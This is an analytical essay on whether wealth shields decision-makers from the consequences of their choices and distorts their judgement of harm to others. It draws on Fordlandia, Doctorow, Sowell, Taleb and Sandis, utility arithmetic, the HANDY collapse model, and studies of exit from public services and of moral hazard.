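# How wealth shields decision-makers from the consequences of their choices, and what this does to their judgement of risk and harm to others

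## The argument, premise by premise

Economists and social critics have long argued that people judge risks badly when someone else bears the consequences of their mistakes. Some critics apply this argument to the very rich, who can make a bad decision, or several, and go on living as before because their fortunes absorb losses that would ruin most people. These critics conclude that the very rich come to give too little weight to the harm their choices do to others, and put too much faith in simple remedies for complicated problems. Some mean that the rich knowingly let other people bear the harm, while others mean that the rich misjudge how great it is. These two claims need different evidence, but writers often make both at once.

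The novelist and technology critic Cory Doctorow (2026) makes both in *Billionaires are a danger to themselves and (especially) us*. In Doctorow's telling, Henry Ford feared in 1928 that foreign growers could cut off his supply of rubber, so he took over a large tract of Brazilian forest and ordered a town built there. The town, Fordlandia, was to be a replica of Dearborn, his company town in Michigan. The prefabricated houses had windows placed for southern sun, which made sense in Michigan but was backwards south of the equator. Ford's architects told him this and proposed that the factory flip the design. Ford still wanted a replica, so the houses were built with their windows on the wrong side.

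The story about the windows may be a legend. Doctorow's link for it leads to a 2010 Boing Boing review, titled *Fordlandia*, of a history of the town. The review describes Ford's "distant edicts" and his contempt for expertise but does not mention the windows. The geography also casts doubt on the story. Fordlandia lies less than four degrees south of the equator, where the noon sun is to the north for roughly seven months of the year and to the south for the other five, so facing a house the wrong way would make little difference.

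The roofs are better documented. Grandin (2009) recounts in *Fordlandia*, the history under review, that after workers rioted in December 1930, the new manager, Archibald Johnston, replaced their straw village with more than a hundred adobe houses that had palm roofs, running water and electricity. Head office in Dearborn wanted Midwestern bungalows. Johnston wrote back that people were happy in the thatched houses, but he was overruled, and by the end of 1933 the town had over two hundred "modern" ones. Ford's engineers had chosen metal roofs lined with asbestos to repel the sun, but the roofs held the heat in, and a priest who worked there remembered the houses as "hotter than the gates of hell". The Henry Ford's *Employee Housing, Fordlandia, Brazil, June 1932*, a museum note on a photograph of the houses, likewise attributes their unsuitability for the climate to management's Midwestern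 taste. Ford never visited the town, according to American Heritage, so he never felt the heat in these houses himself.

### The four premises

The argument that Doctorow hangs on this story has four parts:

1. Wealth removes the cost of failure.
2. People who do not bear that cost lose a motive to avoid mistakes, and also a source of information about them.
3. They therefore underweight the harm that their choices do to others.
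4. They also overrate simple fixes, a simple fix being a single measure put forward for a problem that has many interacting causes.

The first premise concerns *insulation*, meaning whatever keeps the consequences of a bad decision from reaching the person who made it. Someone with full cover who scrapes a rental car against a gatepost can hand back the keys and pay nothing. Money is only one kind of insulation (distance is another, and so is an employer who pays the fines), but it protects against many losses at once. In 1931, for example, Ford's company was running the first deficit in its history and the price of rubber was falling, yet Ford put more money into the town. Grandin puts the total at tens of millions of dollars over nearly two decades. Ford lost that money, but he was rich enough to lose it and stay enormously rich.

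Doctorow argues the second premise from his own experience. When he believes something stupid, it tends to get him into trouble, and he sometimes learns from it. A rich person can instead collect people who agree with him, and so grows more wrong. This involves two mechanisms, since he may suffer no loss from his mistake, or the loss may occur somewhere and nobody tells him. Grandin has some evidence for the second. An assistant recalled that Ford, when he was filling his museum of Americana, was afraid of experts who might disagree with him, and in the Amazon Ford did without botanists. To show the danger of agreeable company, Doctorow links to an article about Steve Jobs and alternative medicine. The example is an odd fit for the argument, because flattery can mislead people whom money does not protect, and if Jobs chose badly, the harm fell on him.

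The "therefore" in the third premise marks a large step. The first two premises concern costs that would otherwise have come back to the decision-maker, while the third concerns costs to other people, many of which would never have come back to the decision-maker, rich or poor. Economists call these costs *externalities*, a term that covers any cost or benefit of a choice that falls on people who had no part in it. A man who burns garden waste on a still evening saves himself a trip to the dump, and his neighbours have to shut their windows. He need not be rich to do this, and a poor farmer whose slurry runs into a stream gets no bill for it either.

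Wealth might add separation between decision-makers and the harm they cause. The man with the bonfire has to face his neighbours the next morning, and some of the smoke gets into his own house, but someone with enough money can live upwind. The people harmed may not complain either, in which case the decision-maker doesn't hear about the harm. DBx (2023), writing about political decisions on the economics blog Cafe Hayek, points out that when a decision spreads its costs over multitudes, each person typically does not notice his or her share.

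Another gap in the argument is that missing information should make people guess too high about as often as too low, while the third premise requires them to guess too low. Uneven feedback might explain the difference. An owner who overestimates the damage his factory does will buy equipment he did not need and notice the wasted money. If he underestimates the damage, other people bear the loss. Because he learns only from guessing too high, his guesses could drift down over time. This explanation is reasonable, but it is an extra assumption.

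The judgement at issue is *risk appraisal*, meaning how likely and how bad a person thinks a harm is. It is separate from risk appetite, which is the person's willingness to accept that harm. Two people at the edge of a frozen pond differ in appraisal if one thinks the ice has a one in ten chance of breaking and the other thinks one in a thousand. If they agree that the chance is one in a hundred but only one of them walks out, they differ in appetite. The distinction matters for the rich because their taking a big risk is weak evidence that they have misjudged it. A billionaire who stakes ten million dollars on a long shot may have the odds exactly right and be able to afford the loss.

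Ford fits the fourth premise very well. "My effort is in the direction of simplicity," he once said, and during the Depression he maintained that household gardens would do more against poverty than government relief. Doctorow's modern example is Bill Gates's backing of charter schools, and in an earlier post on his site, Pluralistic, he complains of policy bent towards the "pet theories of billionaire dilettantes". But Ford had made his fortune by simplifying work. By his own count, he had divided the building of a Model T into 7,882 tasks. He might have trusted simple schemes because one had worked so well for him, rather than because he was insulated from failure.

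### Indifference, ignorance and underestimation

In the third premise, "underweight" can mean that people do not care about a cost, do not know about it, or know about it but value it too low. An invented case shows how hard it is to tell these apart.

A factory owner discharges dye into a river upstream of a village. The discharge costs the villagers $500,000 a year in lost fishing and doctors' bills. A treatment plant would cost the owner $200,000 a year, and he does not build one. The villagers have only the brown water to judge him by, and three different kinds of owner could have produced it.

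The indifferent owner knows that the damage comes to about $500,000, but he leaves it out of his calculations because none of it falls on him. The ignorant owner has no estimate of the damage. He lives in a distant city, his manager sends him reports on output, and nobody in the village has his address. The owner who underestimates has seen the colour of the water and counts the villagers' losses as fully as his own, but he thinks they come to $50,000. At that figure, a treatment plant looks like a waste of money for everybody.

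Let *H* be the owner's estimate of the harm in dollars, and let *w* be the weight he gives to a dollar of someone else's loss relative to a dollar of his own. He builds the plant if *w* × *H* is more than $200,000. If his estimate is correct, he builds as long as he values a villager's dollar at more than 40 cents. If he values a villager's dollar as much as his own, he builds as long as his estimate is above $200,000. An observer who sees him refuse can therefore tell that the product is too small, but not whether *H*, *w* or both are too low.

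A penalty would not help to tell them apart either, because all three owners would build the plant as soon as they heard of a $500,000 annual fine for the discharge. A better test would be to send each of them a sound survey of the damage, with no pressure from a lawsuit or the press. The owner who was merely ignorant would build the plant, if he cares at all. The indifferent owner would file the survey and do nothing. The owner who underestimates the damage might or might not build, since he could correct his estimate or dispute the survey's method. If he disputed the method, he would look just like the indifferent owner making excuses.

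To tell those two apart, an investigator needs the owner's honest estimate of the harm. Company memos from before the dispute might contain it, as might the sum set aside for claims. The investigator could also offer the owner good money for correctly predicting next year's cases at the village clinic. An indifferent owner will predict accurately, because he has known about the harm all along. An owner who forbids his own children to swim below the outfall also knows about it.

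Real owners are harder to classify. One who turned down a cheap water test chose not to find out what is in the river, which is morally closer to indifference than to ignorance. Even with all of this evidence, the investigator could not tell what effect wealth has. To learn that, he has to compare rich owners with poorer ones who live equally far from the river, or compare two equally rich owners, only one of whom drinks from it.

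Fordlandia offers some evidence of each. The engineers who chose the metal roofs wanted to keep the houses cool but got the physics wrong, which was misjudgement rather than callousness. Johnston suspected that Ford was ill-informed about Boa Vista, the plantation site. When Ford wanted a garden plot with every house, Johnston wrote to Dearborn wondering "if the picture of Boa Vista has been properly presented to him". But officials in Dearborn could not claim ignorance about the thatched houses, because they had Johnston's letter. The letter does not show whether they disbelieved him or did not much mind how labourers slept.

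Doctorow moves between the readings without marking the change. His story about Ford and the windows is about error, but his next long example is an investor who, on Doctorow's own account, made no error. In 2024 the hedge fund Elliott Investment Management bought an 11% stake in Southwest Airlines and forced changes to the board, after which the airline dropped its free checked bags and open seating. The fund then sold shares at a profit. Doctorow blames its head, Paul Singer (whom he calls "Peter"), for the daily misery of millions of passengers. If he is right about all of it, Singer's judgement served Singer well and harmed other people, so Doctorow is accusing him of indifference. Doctorow adds that such wealth inflicts "a lasting neurological injury" that stops its owner from seeing how wrong he is, but he offers no evidence for the injury. His better point is that hurting people is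 often profitable, and the profit buys more insulation from the consequences, which makes it easier to hurt people again. This can happen without any such injury, even when the wealthy judge risk and harm accurately.

### Who makes the argument, and against whom

Doctorow calls the outlook of the very rich "billionaireism". He does not define the term, but he says its worst belief is that markets reward merit, so whatever the richest people want must be right. In the media theorist Douglas Rushkoff's version of the argument, insulation is the goal rather than a side effect. He told Tech Policy Press that wealthy technologists use an "insulation equation" to work out how much money they need to protect themselves from the reality they create by earning it, so in his account they know quite well what they are doing.

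The American economist Thomas Sowell makes much the same argument from the right, against officials and intellectuals. His best-known line is about leaving decisions to "people who pay no price for being wrong", which Morgan (2025), in *A Mind that Matters*, reads as an attack on bureaucracy. Sowell wrote the same of the intelligentsia in *Intellectuals and Race* (2013), and in an interview excerpted by Mises Wire he called it "the secret of their influence". In a passage reprinted by Econlib, he explains that decision-makers in a market get "continuous and consequential feedback" that can force them to adjust, while those in politics get no feedback that is as hard to escape. In September 2025 he told an interviewer at the Hoover Institution that losses matter as much as profits because they make people stop doing what does not work, whereas taxpayer-funded schools can go on being wrong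 for generations.

This is almost exactly the second premise. Sowell and Doctorow agree that people need to feel the consequences of their mistakes, but disagree about who escapes them. Sowell thinks business owners bear the consequences of theirs. Doctorow thinks an owner can become too rich to notice, and he dismisses as circular the reply that markets take money away from people who use it badly. Fordlandia partly supports both views. Ford responded to his losses by spending more, as Doctorow would expect, but after seventeen years, in 1945, the land went back to Brazil, as Sowell would expect. The two writers also disagree about charter schools, which are publicly funded but run outside the ordinary school system. Doctorow considers them a rich man's blunder, while Sowell wrote a book defending them.

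Nassim Taleb, a former options trader who writes about risk, fits neither camp neatly because he attacks both bankers whom governments rescue and officials who plan wars from a safe distance. With the philosopher Constantine Sandis, he has argued for making people share in the losses they might cause.

In March 2020 Sowell wrote on Twitter that it is easy to go on being wrong when others bear the consequences. DBx (2020) thought this indisputable, but noticed that supporters and opponents of the pandemic lockdowns could each agree with it and think of the other side. Readers should therefore be cautious with the argument. An opponent's insulation from consequences is at most a reason to expect any mistake to last, and does not show that the opponent is mistaken. Even that is only a tendency. In the Hoover interview the host read out an old claim of Sowell's about test results at a black high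 school in Washington in 1899, and Sowell stopped him to say that it was wrong. He had taken the claim from another writer and later did the research himself, although no loss had forced him to.

Sowell's targets also show that wealth is not essential to being protected from the consequences of a decision. Wealth is a stock of assets, while power is the ability to impose decisions on other people. An office gives its holder some power and often some protection, whatever the salary. Education gives knowledge and perhaps too much confidence in it. Wealth, power, office and education often occur together, so if a survey finds that rich people worry less about some danger, the cause may be their schooling or seniority. But a person can have some of these without the others. A lottery winner has money but nobody to command. A school official on an ordinary wage can be as safe from the results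 of a bad policy as a billionaire. Henry Ford had wealth and power but so little schooling that, when a lawyer asked him in court in 1919 who Benedict Arnold was, he guessed that Arnold was a writer.

Doctorow writes that everyone holds some foolish beliefs, and that the rich can impose theirs on a whole city. This part of his case is only about power, and it would be true and serious even if rich people judged risks as well as anyone else.

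The riot of 1930 is a useful check on the rest of the argument, because the acting manager, John Rogge, misjudged the workers even though he was not rich and lived on the plantation himself. Rogge, a lumberjack from Michigan, was exposed enough to keep a tug and a launch ready upriver, away from the main dock. After consulting Dearborn, he decided that the company would deduct the price of meals in its new dining hall from the workers' pay, and the riot began in that hall.

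## How wealth cushions a loss

Henry Ford could lose tens of millions of dollars in the Amazon because he had a *buffer*, enough wealth to absorb a loss without changing how its owner lives. Whether a sum is large enough depends on the loss. Two thousand dollars in savings is a buffer against a broken boiler but almost no help against a lawsuit. In *Wealth Accumulation and De‐Risking Strategies Among High‐Wealth Individuals*, an interview study from Britain, Carmichael (2023) lists illness, divorce and job loss among the events whose effects private wealth can soften, and notes that this wealth matters most in countries where the state provides the least support.

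Money also protects people by buying private substitutes for things the public shares, such as bottled water, private schooling and security guards. It lets them leave a place where conditions have worsened. The wealthy hire accountants, lawyers and financial advisers to preserve their fortunes and reduce their taxes. One of Carmichael's interviewees had seen people spend $900,000 on lawyers and accountants to save $1 million in tax. Limited liability, which caps an owner's loss at the amount invested, is a much cheaper legal protection.

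A financial buffer makes a loss easier to bear, but the person can still see the loss, as Ford's accountants could see how much the rubber was costing him. The buffer therefore mostly weakens the motive to avoid mistakes. Moving away from a failing school or a dirty river weakens that motive too, and the person also stops hearing about the problem.

### A coin toss at two levels of wealth

Suppose a coin toss pays $150,000 on heads and costs $100,000 on tails. On average it is worth $25,000. A person who owns $120,000 in all would still be wise to refuse, because tails would leave her with $20,000.

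Economists often describe this kind of caution with *logarithmic utility*, which means that the benefit a person gets from wealth rises with the logarithm of that wealth. Each doubling then adds the same benefit, whether it takes someone from $10,000 to $20,000 or from $10 million to $20 million. The certain final wealth that would give the same average benefit as the toss is the square root of the two possible final sums multiplied together. The toss is worth that amount minus the person's starting wealth.

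| Wealth before | After heads | After tails | Equally good certain sum | Value of the toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $120,000 | $270,000 | $20,000 | about $73,500 | about −$46,500 |
| $300,000 | $450,000 | $200,000 | $300,000 | $0 |
| $10,000,000 | $10,150,000 | $9,900,000 | about $10,024,200 | about +$24,200 |

A fair coin toss that wins $150,000 or loses $100,000 gains $25,000 on average. If a person's utility is the logarithm of their wealth, someone with $120,000 should be willing to pay up to $46,500 to avoid the toss. Someone with $10 million should take it, and should value it at only about $800 less than its average gain. The toss is worth taking only for people with more than $300,000.

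These figures do not depend on an extreme fear of loss. *The Welfare State with Private Alternatives* (Busemeyer and Iversen, 2020) describes the logarithmic function as a mild degree of risk aversion, with a value of 1 on the usual scale. Raising that value to 2 makes the toss worth about minus $82,800 to the poorer person but hardly changes its worth to the richer one, which is about plus $23,400.

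The rich person who accepts is not making a mistake. Both people know the odds and the stakes, so they appraise the risk in the same way, and the calculation assigns them the same attitude to risk, so they differ only in what they own. In *Fretting about Modest Risks Is a Mistake*, Rabin and Bazerman (2019) argue that people should go by the average outcome whenever they can afford the loss, and save their caution for losses that would change their lives. They would therefore consider refusing to be the mistake.

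Rabin and Bazerman's main reason is that people face many small risks. In 1963 the economist Paul Samuelson described offering a colleague a coin toss that would win him $200 or lose him $100. The colleague refused, but said he would accept a hundred such tosses. He had a point, since the chance of losing any money over the hundred is about 1 in 2,300. A buffer allows a person to play the whole series. If each loss were $100,000, someone with $10 million could lose ninety-nine times in a row and still have $100,000, whereas someone with $120,000 could not cover a second loss. Rabin and Bazerman warn that spreading risk over many bets works only if the bets are independent of each other, so it gives less protection to a founder whose whole fortune is in one company's shares.

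People without savings can buy protection, but it is often badly overpriced. Rabin and Bazerman estimate that roughly 20% of premiums for extended warranties and 10% for rental-car insurance are returned in claims. Even a driver who claims for a scrape has usually paid far too much for cover. A rich driver can decline it, pay for the occasional scrape and come out ahead. A poorer driver who keeps buying it has less money saved for the next bill, and Rabin and Bazerman point out that savings are the cheapest buffer.

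### When someone else pays for tails

In another version of the toss, the person with $10 million still collects $150,000 on heads, but the person with $120,000 loses the $100,000 on tails.

Suppose the rich chooser is decent and counts her loss exactly as if it were his own. He imagines losing $100,000, which is 1% of what he has. On the logarithmic scale, a loss of that size would take away 0.010 units, while winning $150,000 would add 0.015. At even odds the toss looks good to him, so he goes ahead.

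The woman who pays the $100,000 loses five-sixths of everything she owns. Her loss is 1.79 units, about 178 times his. He would have to lose more than $8.3 million to be hurt as badly.

He has taken her into account, and he has the odds and the dollars right. In the case of the factory owner and the river, his estimate *H* would be correct and his weight *w* would be 1. He would still greatly underestimate the harm, because losing the same amount of money hurts her more than it would hurt him. This is a misjudgement, though a critic could easily take it for indifference.

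The figure of 178 needs some caution because it assumes that one curve describes everybody and that well-being can be compared between people, which many economists have refused to assume. But even without the curve, it is clear that losing five-sixths of one's wealth is worse than losing a hundredth of it. People who are not rich can also make the mistake. A poor person who judged by her own wealth would greatly overestimate the harm of a millionaire's loss, and an official on a modest salary who adds up everyone's gains and losses in dollars makes exactly the same error as the rich man. Asking how much the other person has is enough to avoid it. The arithmetic gives the size of the error for anyone who fails to ask, but it cannot show how many rich people fail to.

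### Rich people who do not feel safe

Carmichael's interviews don't fit the first premise well. She spoke to 35 people, each with at least £250,000 in financial assets, which puts them in roughly the top 5% in the United Kingdom by wealth. That group owns about £1.5 million per person on average. All of the interviewees said their main reason for building up wealth was to pay for retirement, and they worried that it would not be enough. One man feared that years of long-term care for himself or his wife would use up their money. Another thought that a person with 50 million in the bank could be down to 10 million after a couple of stupid moves, and "in a tent" after one more.

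Carmichael calls the fear seemingly groundless and explains it by loss aversion, the tendency to feel losses more keenly than equal gains. That seems right for the fear about the tent, but the fear of care costs is more reasonable than she allows. According to the figures she quotes, people in this group hold about 42% of their wealth in private pensions, 31% in property, and only about 16% (some £240,000) in financial assets. Two people who need care for several years could spend much of that £240,000.

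The interviews also show that the size of the buffer a person needs depends on how they live. One interviewee said that "enough" meant being able to keep the same lifestyle after retiring. By that standard, a fortune that would make most families safe for life may leave a heavy spender anxious.

Still, the 35 interviewees were less exposed than they felt. All of them owned their homes, and a bad year in the markets was not going to make any of them homeless. The premise that wealth protects people from the consequences of failure therefore holds, at least for ordinary failures. The interviews cast more doubt on the next step in the argument, that people protected in this way lose the motive to avoid mistakes. The interviewees had plenty of motive. Several blamed emotion, ego or hubris for bad investments, and one man paid a money manager to act as a "gatekeeper", because otherwise "I'll make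 stupid moves." Hiring someone to restrain him is the opposite of the flattery that Doctorow describes.

It is doubtful how far this applies to billionaires. Carmichael found her interviewees through finance conferences, LinkedIn and personal introductions, and she had no poorer group to compare them with. Their fears were also about their own money. Someone who worries about his pension may manage it very carefully without taking any more care over how his investments affect other people. He may even take less care if he feels he needs every pound.

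### A model in which the rich starve last

A buffer might also delay the moment at which a whole ruling class feels the damage it is doing. Motesharrei, Rivas and Kalnay (2014), in *Human and nature dynamics (HANDY)*, built a mathematical model of societies that collapse. They started from the equations that ecologists use for wolves and rabbits, with people as the wolves and nature as the rabbits, and then split the people into two classes and allowed them to store a surplus. The model follows four quantities from year to year:

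- **Commoners** do all the work of extraction. Their number grows with births and shrinks with deaths.
- **Elites** also grow with births and shrink with deaths, but extract nothing.
- **Nature** regrows by γ*N*(λ − *N*) and loses δ*CN*, where *N* is the amount of nature, λ its maximum, γ its rate of regrowth, *C* the number of Commoners and δ the rate at which each of them depletes it.
- **Wealth** gains the δ*CN* that Commoners extract, and loses whatever the two classes consume.

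While Wealth stays above a threshold, each Commoner receives a subsistence wage and each Elite receives κ times as much, with κ set at 1, 10 or 100. When Wealth falls below the threshold, everyone's consumption falls in proportion. A class's death rate rises only when its own members get less than subsistence, climbing from 1% a year towards a famine rate of 7%.

If κ is 100 and Wealth falls to half the threshold, each Commoner gets half of what subsistence requires. Commoners then die at 4% a year, faster than the standard birth rate of 3% can replace them. Each Elite still gets fifty times subsistence, so Elites die at the normal 1% and their number keeps growing. Their death rate starts to rise only when Wealth falls below a hundredth of the threshold.

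In one run, Motesharrei and colleagues set depletion at the rate that would support the largest lasting population if there were no Elites, then started with a very small number of Elites. For about 500 years the society looks like one without Elites. Then the Elites multiply and draw down Wealth, the Commoners die out, the Elites die out after them, and nature recovers. In another run, with depletion fifteen times as high, nature collapses too. A society with κ at 10 can stabilize without collapsing if birth rates are right, but in the example given, the Commoners have a birth rate of 6.5%, so their number holds steady only if they die at the same rate, which is close to permanent famine.

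Motesharrei and colleagues conclude that a "buffer of wealth" lets Elites carry on with "business as usual" as catastrophe approaches. They think this may help explain why Roman and Maya rulers seem to have been oblivious to the danger. They add that opponents of reform can cite a long run of good centuries to support their case.

The equations give fair support to the claim that the rich would starve last, but much weaker support to the claim that they would be the last to notice a problem. The model contains no beliefs or decisions, so its Elites cannot be oblivious to a problem or respond to one. The Elites die later than the Commoners, but when Wealth falls to half the threshold, both groups' consumption is halved in the same year. On the logarithmic scale used for the coin toss, halving consumption is an equal loss at every level. Real aristocrats would notice if their income halved,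 and would want to know why.

Motesharrei and colleagues acknowledge other simplifications. They call the model a tool for thought experiments and do not claim that it describes any particular society. It holds κ constant within each run, combines forests, fossil fuels and sunlight into one stock of nature, and assumes that technology's good and bad effects on resource use cancel out. The World Socialist Web Site (2014) called the model's disregard for history a fatal flaw, and argued that any universal explanation simple enough to run on a computer must oversimplify modern capitalism. The site has its own theory of what is wrong with capitalism, but its objection applies well to the constant κ. Strikes, reforms and wars have changed the division between rich and poor many times, and the rich sometimes made concessions out of fear.

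*Ensemble Kalman Inverse Parameter Estimation for Human and Nature Dynamics Two* (Karpovich, 2023) statistically estimates the parameters of a later version. This version projects that world population could collapse by 2200 under current policies, and that voluntary family planning, less inequality and, above all, a rapid expansion of renewable energy could prevent the collapse. Rapid resource depletion causes the projected collapse, so the projections provide little evidence either way about what elites notice.

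### Leaving instead of repairing

Wealth can also let people escape a problem while it is still small enough to fix. The economist Albert Hirschman observed that people who are unhappy with an organisation can complain (*voice*) or leave (*exit*). When leaving is easy, those who can afford it stop pressing for improvements. If a lawyer moves her daughter from a school with a leaking classroom roof to a private school, the roof still leaks and the head teacher gets fewer complaints about it.

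Exit of this kind is common in Latin America. *Opting Out from Public Services and the Social Contract in Latin America* (De La O, Rossel and Manzi, 2023) compared household surveys from seven countries and found that 4% of the poorest tenth of households sent their children to private schools, against 65% of the richest tenth. In opinion polls, people who used private schools or health care thought worse of the public versions and were less inclined to support them. This fits Hirschman's argument, but the polls cannot show which came first, since parents who already thought little of public schools had more reason to pay for private ones.

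Busemeyer and Iversen use the same logarithmic utility as the coin toss to explain why leaving might itself change people's minds. Suppose that a service such as health care is available only from the state, which pays for it with a flat-rate tax on income and gives everyone the same benefit. If *a* is the value people place on the service relative to private spending, each person's preferred tax rate is *a*/(1 + *a*), or one half when *a* = 1. This rate does not depend on income, because a rich person pays more for the same service but misses each dollar less, and with logarithmic utility these two effects cancel exactly.

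When people can also buy a public service privately, those who do so want a tax rate of zero, because they can get the service without paying for anyone else's. Busemeyer and Iversen found support for this in survey data from 20 mostly rich countries, with one important exception. Better-off people still backed a basic safety net for the poor, because no private company sells good insurance against poverty and their own money could not protect them from it. Busemeyer and Iversen also cite studies from Spain and Sweden in which public services stayed popular even though private ones were available.

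When some families leave a public school, the pupils who stay can benefit. According to a study published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, voucher programmes in the United States, which help families pay for private schools, have slightly raised the test scores of public school pupils. Most of that research covers the first years of a programme, so the longer-term effects are less certain. A plausible explanation for the gains is that schools try harder when they lose money for each pupil who leaves. But when a rich family pays private fees on top of its usual taxes, the public school may lose no money, in which case the family's departure puts no pressure on the school to improve.

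### Protection that people only believe in

Hirschman's parents do escape the leaking roof, but the sociologist Andrew Szasz studies people who only think they have escaped. In what he calls an *inverted quarantine*, healthy people try to isolate themselves from surroundings that have become dangerous, whereas an ordinary quarantine isolates the sick to protect everyone else. *Shop Till You Drop?*, a critical review of his book in The New Atlantis, reports that his examples include the flight to the suburbs. His best example is bottled water. *Shopping Our Way to Safety* (2008), an article on the book from his university, UC Santa Cruz, reports that Americans were paying about a thousand times the price of tap water for it. Many brands were little more than treated tap water, and regulators held bottled water to looser standards than the public supply.

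Szasz argues that such purchases act as a political "anesthesia". People who believe they have protected their own families lose interest in cleaning up the water for everyone. The bottled water doesn't have to be safer for this to happen, as long as buyers think it is, so people can be fully exposed to a danger and still act as if they were protected from it.

Teodoro, Zuhlke and Switzer argue in *The Profits of Distrust* that failing public services drive people to buy bottled water from commercial sellers, who profit disproportionately from poor and minority communities. A rich household hardly notices the cost, but a poor one that pays for both tap and bottled water uses up savings that might have protected it against another loss.

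Szasz's most striking case is the fallout-shelter panic of 1961. After an alarming speech by President Kennedy, Americans briefly believed that a family could survive a nuclear attack in its own backyard. *Life* magazine ran drawings of a smiling mother and a pipe-smoking father underground. Szasz considers this sort of protection bound to fail. That is a little too sweeping, because a few feet of earth block most of the radiation from fallout. But a shelter could not provide the hospitals, harvests or electricity that a family would need when it came out two weeks later.

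*‘We will coup whoever we want!’* (Rushkoff, 2023) describes grander modern shelters. The investor Peter Thiel planned a 193-hectare "doomsday" retreat with a spa, a theatre and a meditation lounge, but the plans failed on environmental grounds. Thiel also wants a floating community beyond the reach of governments and of disasters on land, and Elon Musk is convinced that he will build a city on Mars. Rushkoff sees these schemes as driven by the same belief as his "insulation equation", that enough money buys a way out. He calls this belief "The Mindset".

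Rushkoff infers this belief from public statements and building plans, and he writes to ridicule the people who made them. The plans have more ordinary explanations. A man worth $10 billion who spends $20 million on a bunker gives up 0.2% of his fortune. The same share of $120,000 is $240, about the price of some tinned food, a radio and a good torch, and buying those would not suggest that a family thought itself invulnerable. Someone who builds a bunker may also think disaster more likely than his neighbours do, so the bunker does not show that he underrates the danger. Rushkoff's reading would need evidence that shelter owners do less to prevent a catastrophe than equally rich people without shelters, and that they do less because they expect to be spared.

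If they do expect that, many of them are probably wrong. A buffer works against a private loss because the rest of the world carries on and people still accept the owner's money for food, repairs and medical care. In a general collapse, bunker guards would have little reason to keep working for wages that buy nothing. The escape plan in Rushkoff's one example from artificial intelligence has a similar weakness. He writes that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wants to upload his consciousness to the cloud, if the AIs he helped to build and now fears will let him.

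## Moral hazard: taking risks that others pay for

A fortune helps its owner absorb his own losses, whereas insurance, company law and pay contracts can pass them on to someone else. The likely result is what economists call *moral hazard*, which means taking more risk because someone else will pay for the losses. A commuter who has insured his bicycle for its full value may leave it outside the station all weekend with a cheap lock. He can know exactly how many bicycles are stolen there each year and still be right that the cheap lock suits him.

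Limited liability, the legal cap on an owner's loss, can have the same effect on companies. Suppose an owner puts $100,000 into a company, which borrows $900,000 (ignoring interest). A safe project would turn the million into $1,050,000, so he would repay the lenders and keep $150,000. A risky project has an even chance of ending with $1.4 million or $500,000. He keeps $500,000 if it succeeds, but if it fails, he keeps nothing and the lenders lose $400,000.

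The risky project loses $50,000 on average, but it leaves the owner with an average of $250,000, $100,000 more than the safe project would. He can choose it without making any mistake. In terms of the river case, his estimate of the harm, *H*, is exactly right, and he will prefer the risky project as long as *w*, the weight he gives to a dollar of someone else's loss, is below one half.

Lenders can anticipate this and charge more interest or ask for security. A company's neighbours usually have no contract with it, so they have no chance to charge for the risk that it will poison their well, and the cap still limits what they can collect if it does.

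Limited liability matters most to owners who have money elsewhere. Without it, the lenders could pursue the owner for the missing $400,000. If he had $10 million in other assets, he would have to pay, and the risky project would be worth only $50,000 to him on average, so he would choose the safe one. If he had no other assets, the lenders would collect nothing, and he would choose the risky project with or without limited liability. This complicates the premise that wealth shields people from the consequences of failure, because wealth that creditors can reach gives its owner more to lose.

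### Getting paid to hide a loss

A person who manages other people's money may not have to invest even $100,000. Taleb and Sandis (2013), in *The Skin In The Game Heuristic for Protection Against Tail Events*, analyse a manager who receives a share of every gain, pays nothing back after a loss, and keeps the job until the first bad period. A *tail event* is a rare outcome so large that it can outweigh all the ordinary ones. In their simplest version, the sum under management stays constant and each period is independent of the others. Over a long career, the manager's expected total pay is then roughly

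γ × *E*⁺ × *F*⁺ / (1 − *F*⁺)

- **γ** is the manager's share of the gains, such as 0.2.
- ***E*⁺** is the average gain in a good period.
- ***F*⁺** is the probability that a period is good.
- ***F*⁺ / (1 − *F*⁺)** is the average number of good periods before the first bad one. If nine periods in ten are good, it is 0.9 / 0.1, or 9.

The size of the loss in a bad period does not appear in the formula. A manager can raise his expected pay by making bad periods rarer, even if they become so much worse that the client loses money on average.

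Suppose a client gives a manager $100 million to invest, withdraws the gains each year, and dismisses him after the first loss. The manager keeps 20% of the gains. He can choose a steady strategy, which earns a little in most years but loses everything in one year, or a bumpy strategy, which loses a modest amount about every other year.

| | Steady strategy | Bumpy strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Good year | 95% chance of gaining $4 million | 50% chance of gaining $12 million |
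| Bad year | 5% chance of losing $100 million | 50% chance of losing $6 million |
| Average result per year, before fees | −$1.2 million | +$3 million |
| Expected good years before the first loss | 19 | 1 |
| Manager's expected total pay | $15.2 million | $2.4 million |
| Client's expected total return, after fees | −$39.2 million | +$3.6 million |

The manager can expect to earn about six times as much from the strategy that will ruin his client. His pay on the original sum would be the same even if the client had borrowed another $100 million to invest alongside it and lost that too.

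Much of the difference arises because clients dismiss managers after a loss. While employed, the bumpy manager earns more, an average of $1.2 million a year against the steady manager's $760,000. But he lasts only two years on average, while the steady manager lasts twenty. Clients who sack anyone who loses money may mean to be strict, but they give managers a reason to prefer losses that are rare and enormous.

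Past results will not help the client much. After ten years, 60% of steady managers would still have a perfect record, compared with about one in a thousand bumpy ones. In a more extreme case from Taleb and Sandis, losses follow the "eighty-twenty" pattern, and more than 90% of results are better than the true average. They add that success attracts money. If the sum under management grew by 10% after every good year, the steady manager's expected pay over a maximum of twenty years would rise from about $9.8 million to about $23.8 million, and the eventual loss would be larger too. Their example is IndyMac, a firm that failed in the subprime crisis after its risks had grown for years without a loss.

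The formula assumes that managers lose only their jobs. Taleb and Sandis count reputational damage as a form of exposure, and a surgeon who botches an operation may well lose future patients. They think this exposure protects people less in finance, where the gains can be large enough to outweigh the damage and managers can often shift the blame.

### Exposure as a filter

The steady manager may know that his strategy will eventually fail, or he may believe he has found a safe way to earn 4%. His pay is the same in either case. In a footnote, Taleb and Sandis call the first a crook of randomness and describe the second as fooled by it. The same distinction separates people who knowingly leave losses to others from people who misjudge those losses.

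Sharing in the losses should quickly deter crooks, who know what they are doing. It may not deter people who are fooled about the risk, because they do not think they are taking much of one. Taleb and Sandis argue that exposure to losses removes these people more slowly. This can work even if they never learn anything. A bad driver eventually crashes and can no longer kill other people, and an unskilled forecaster who bets on his own forecasts goes bankrupt.

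Removing reckless people through their own failures would work most slowly for the rare events that worry Taleb and Sandis most. If a reckless strategy has a 1% chance of failing each year, 74% of the people who follow it for thirty years will retire before it fails. When it does fail, it also tends to harm other people.

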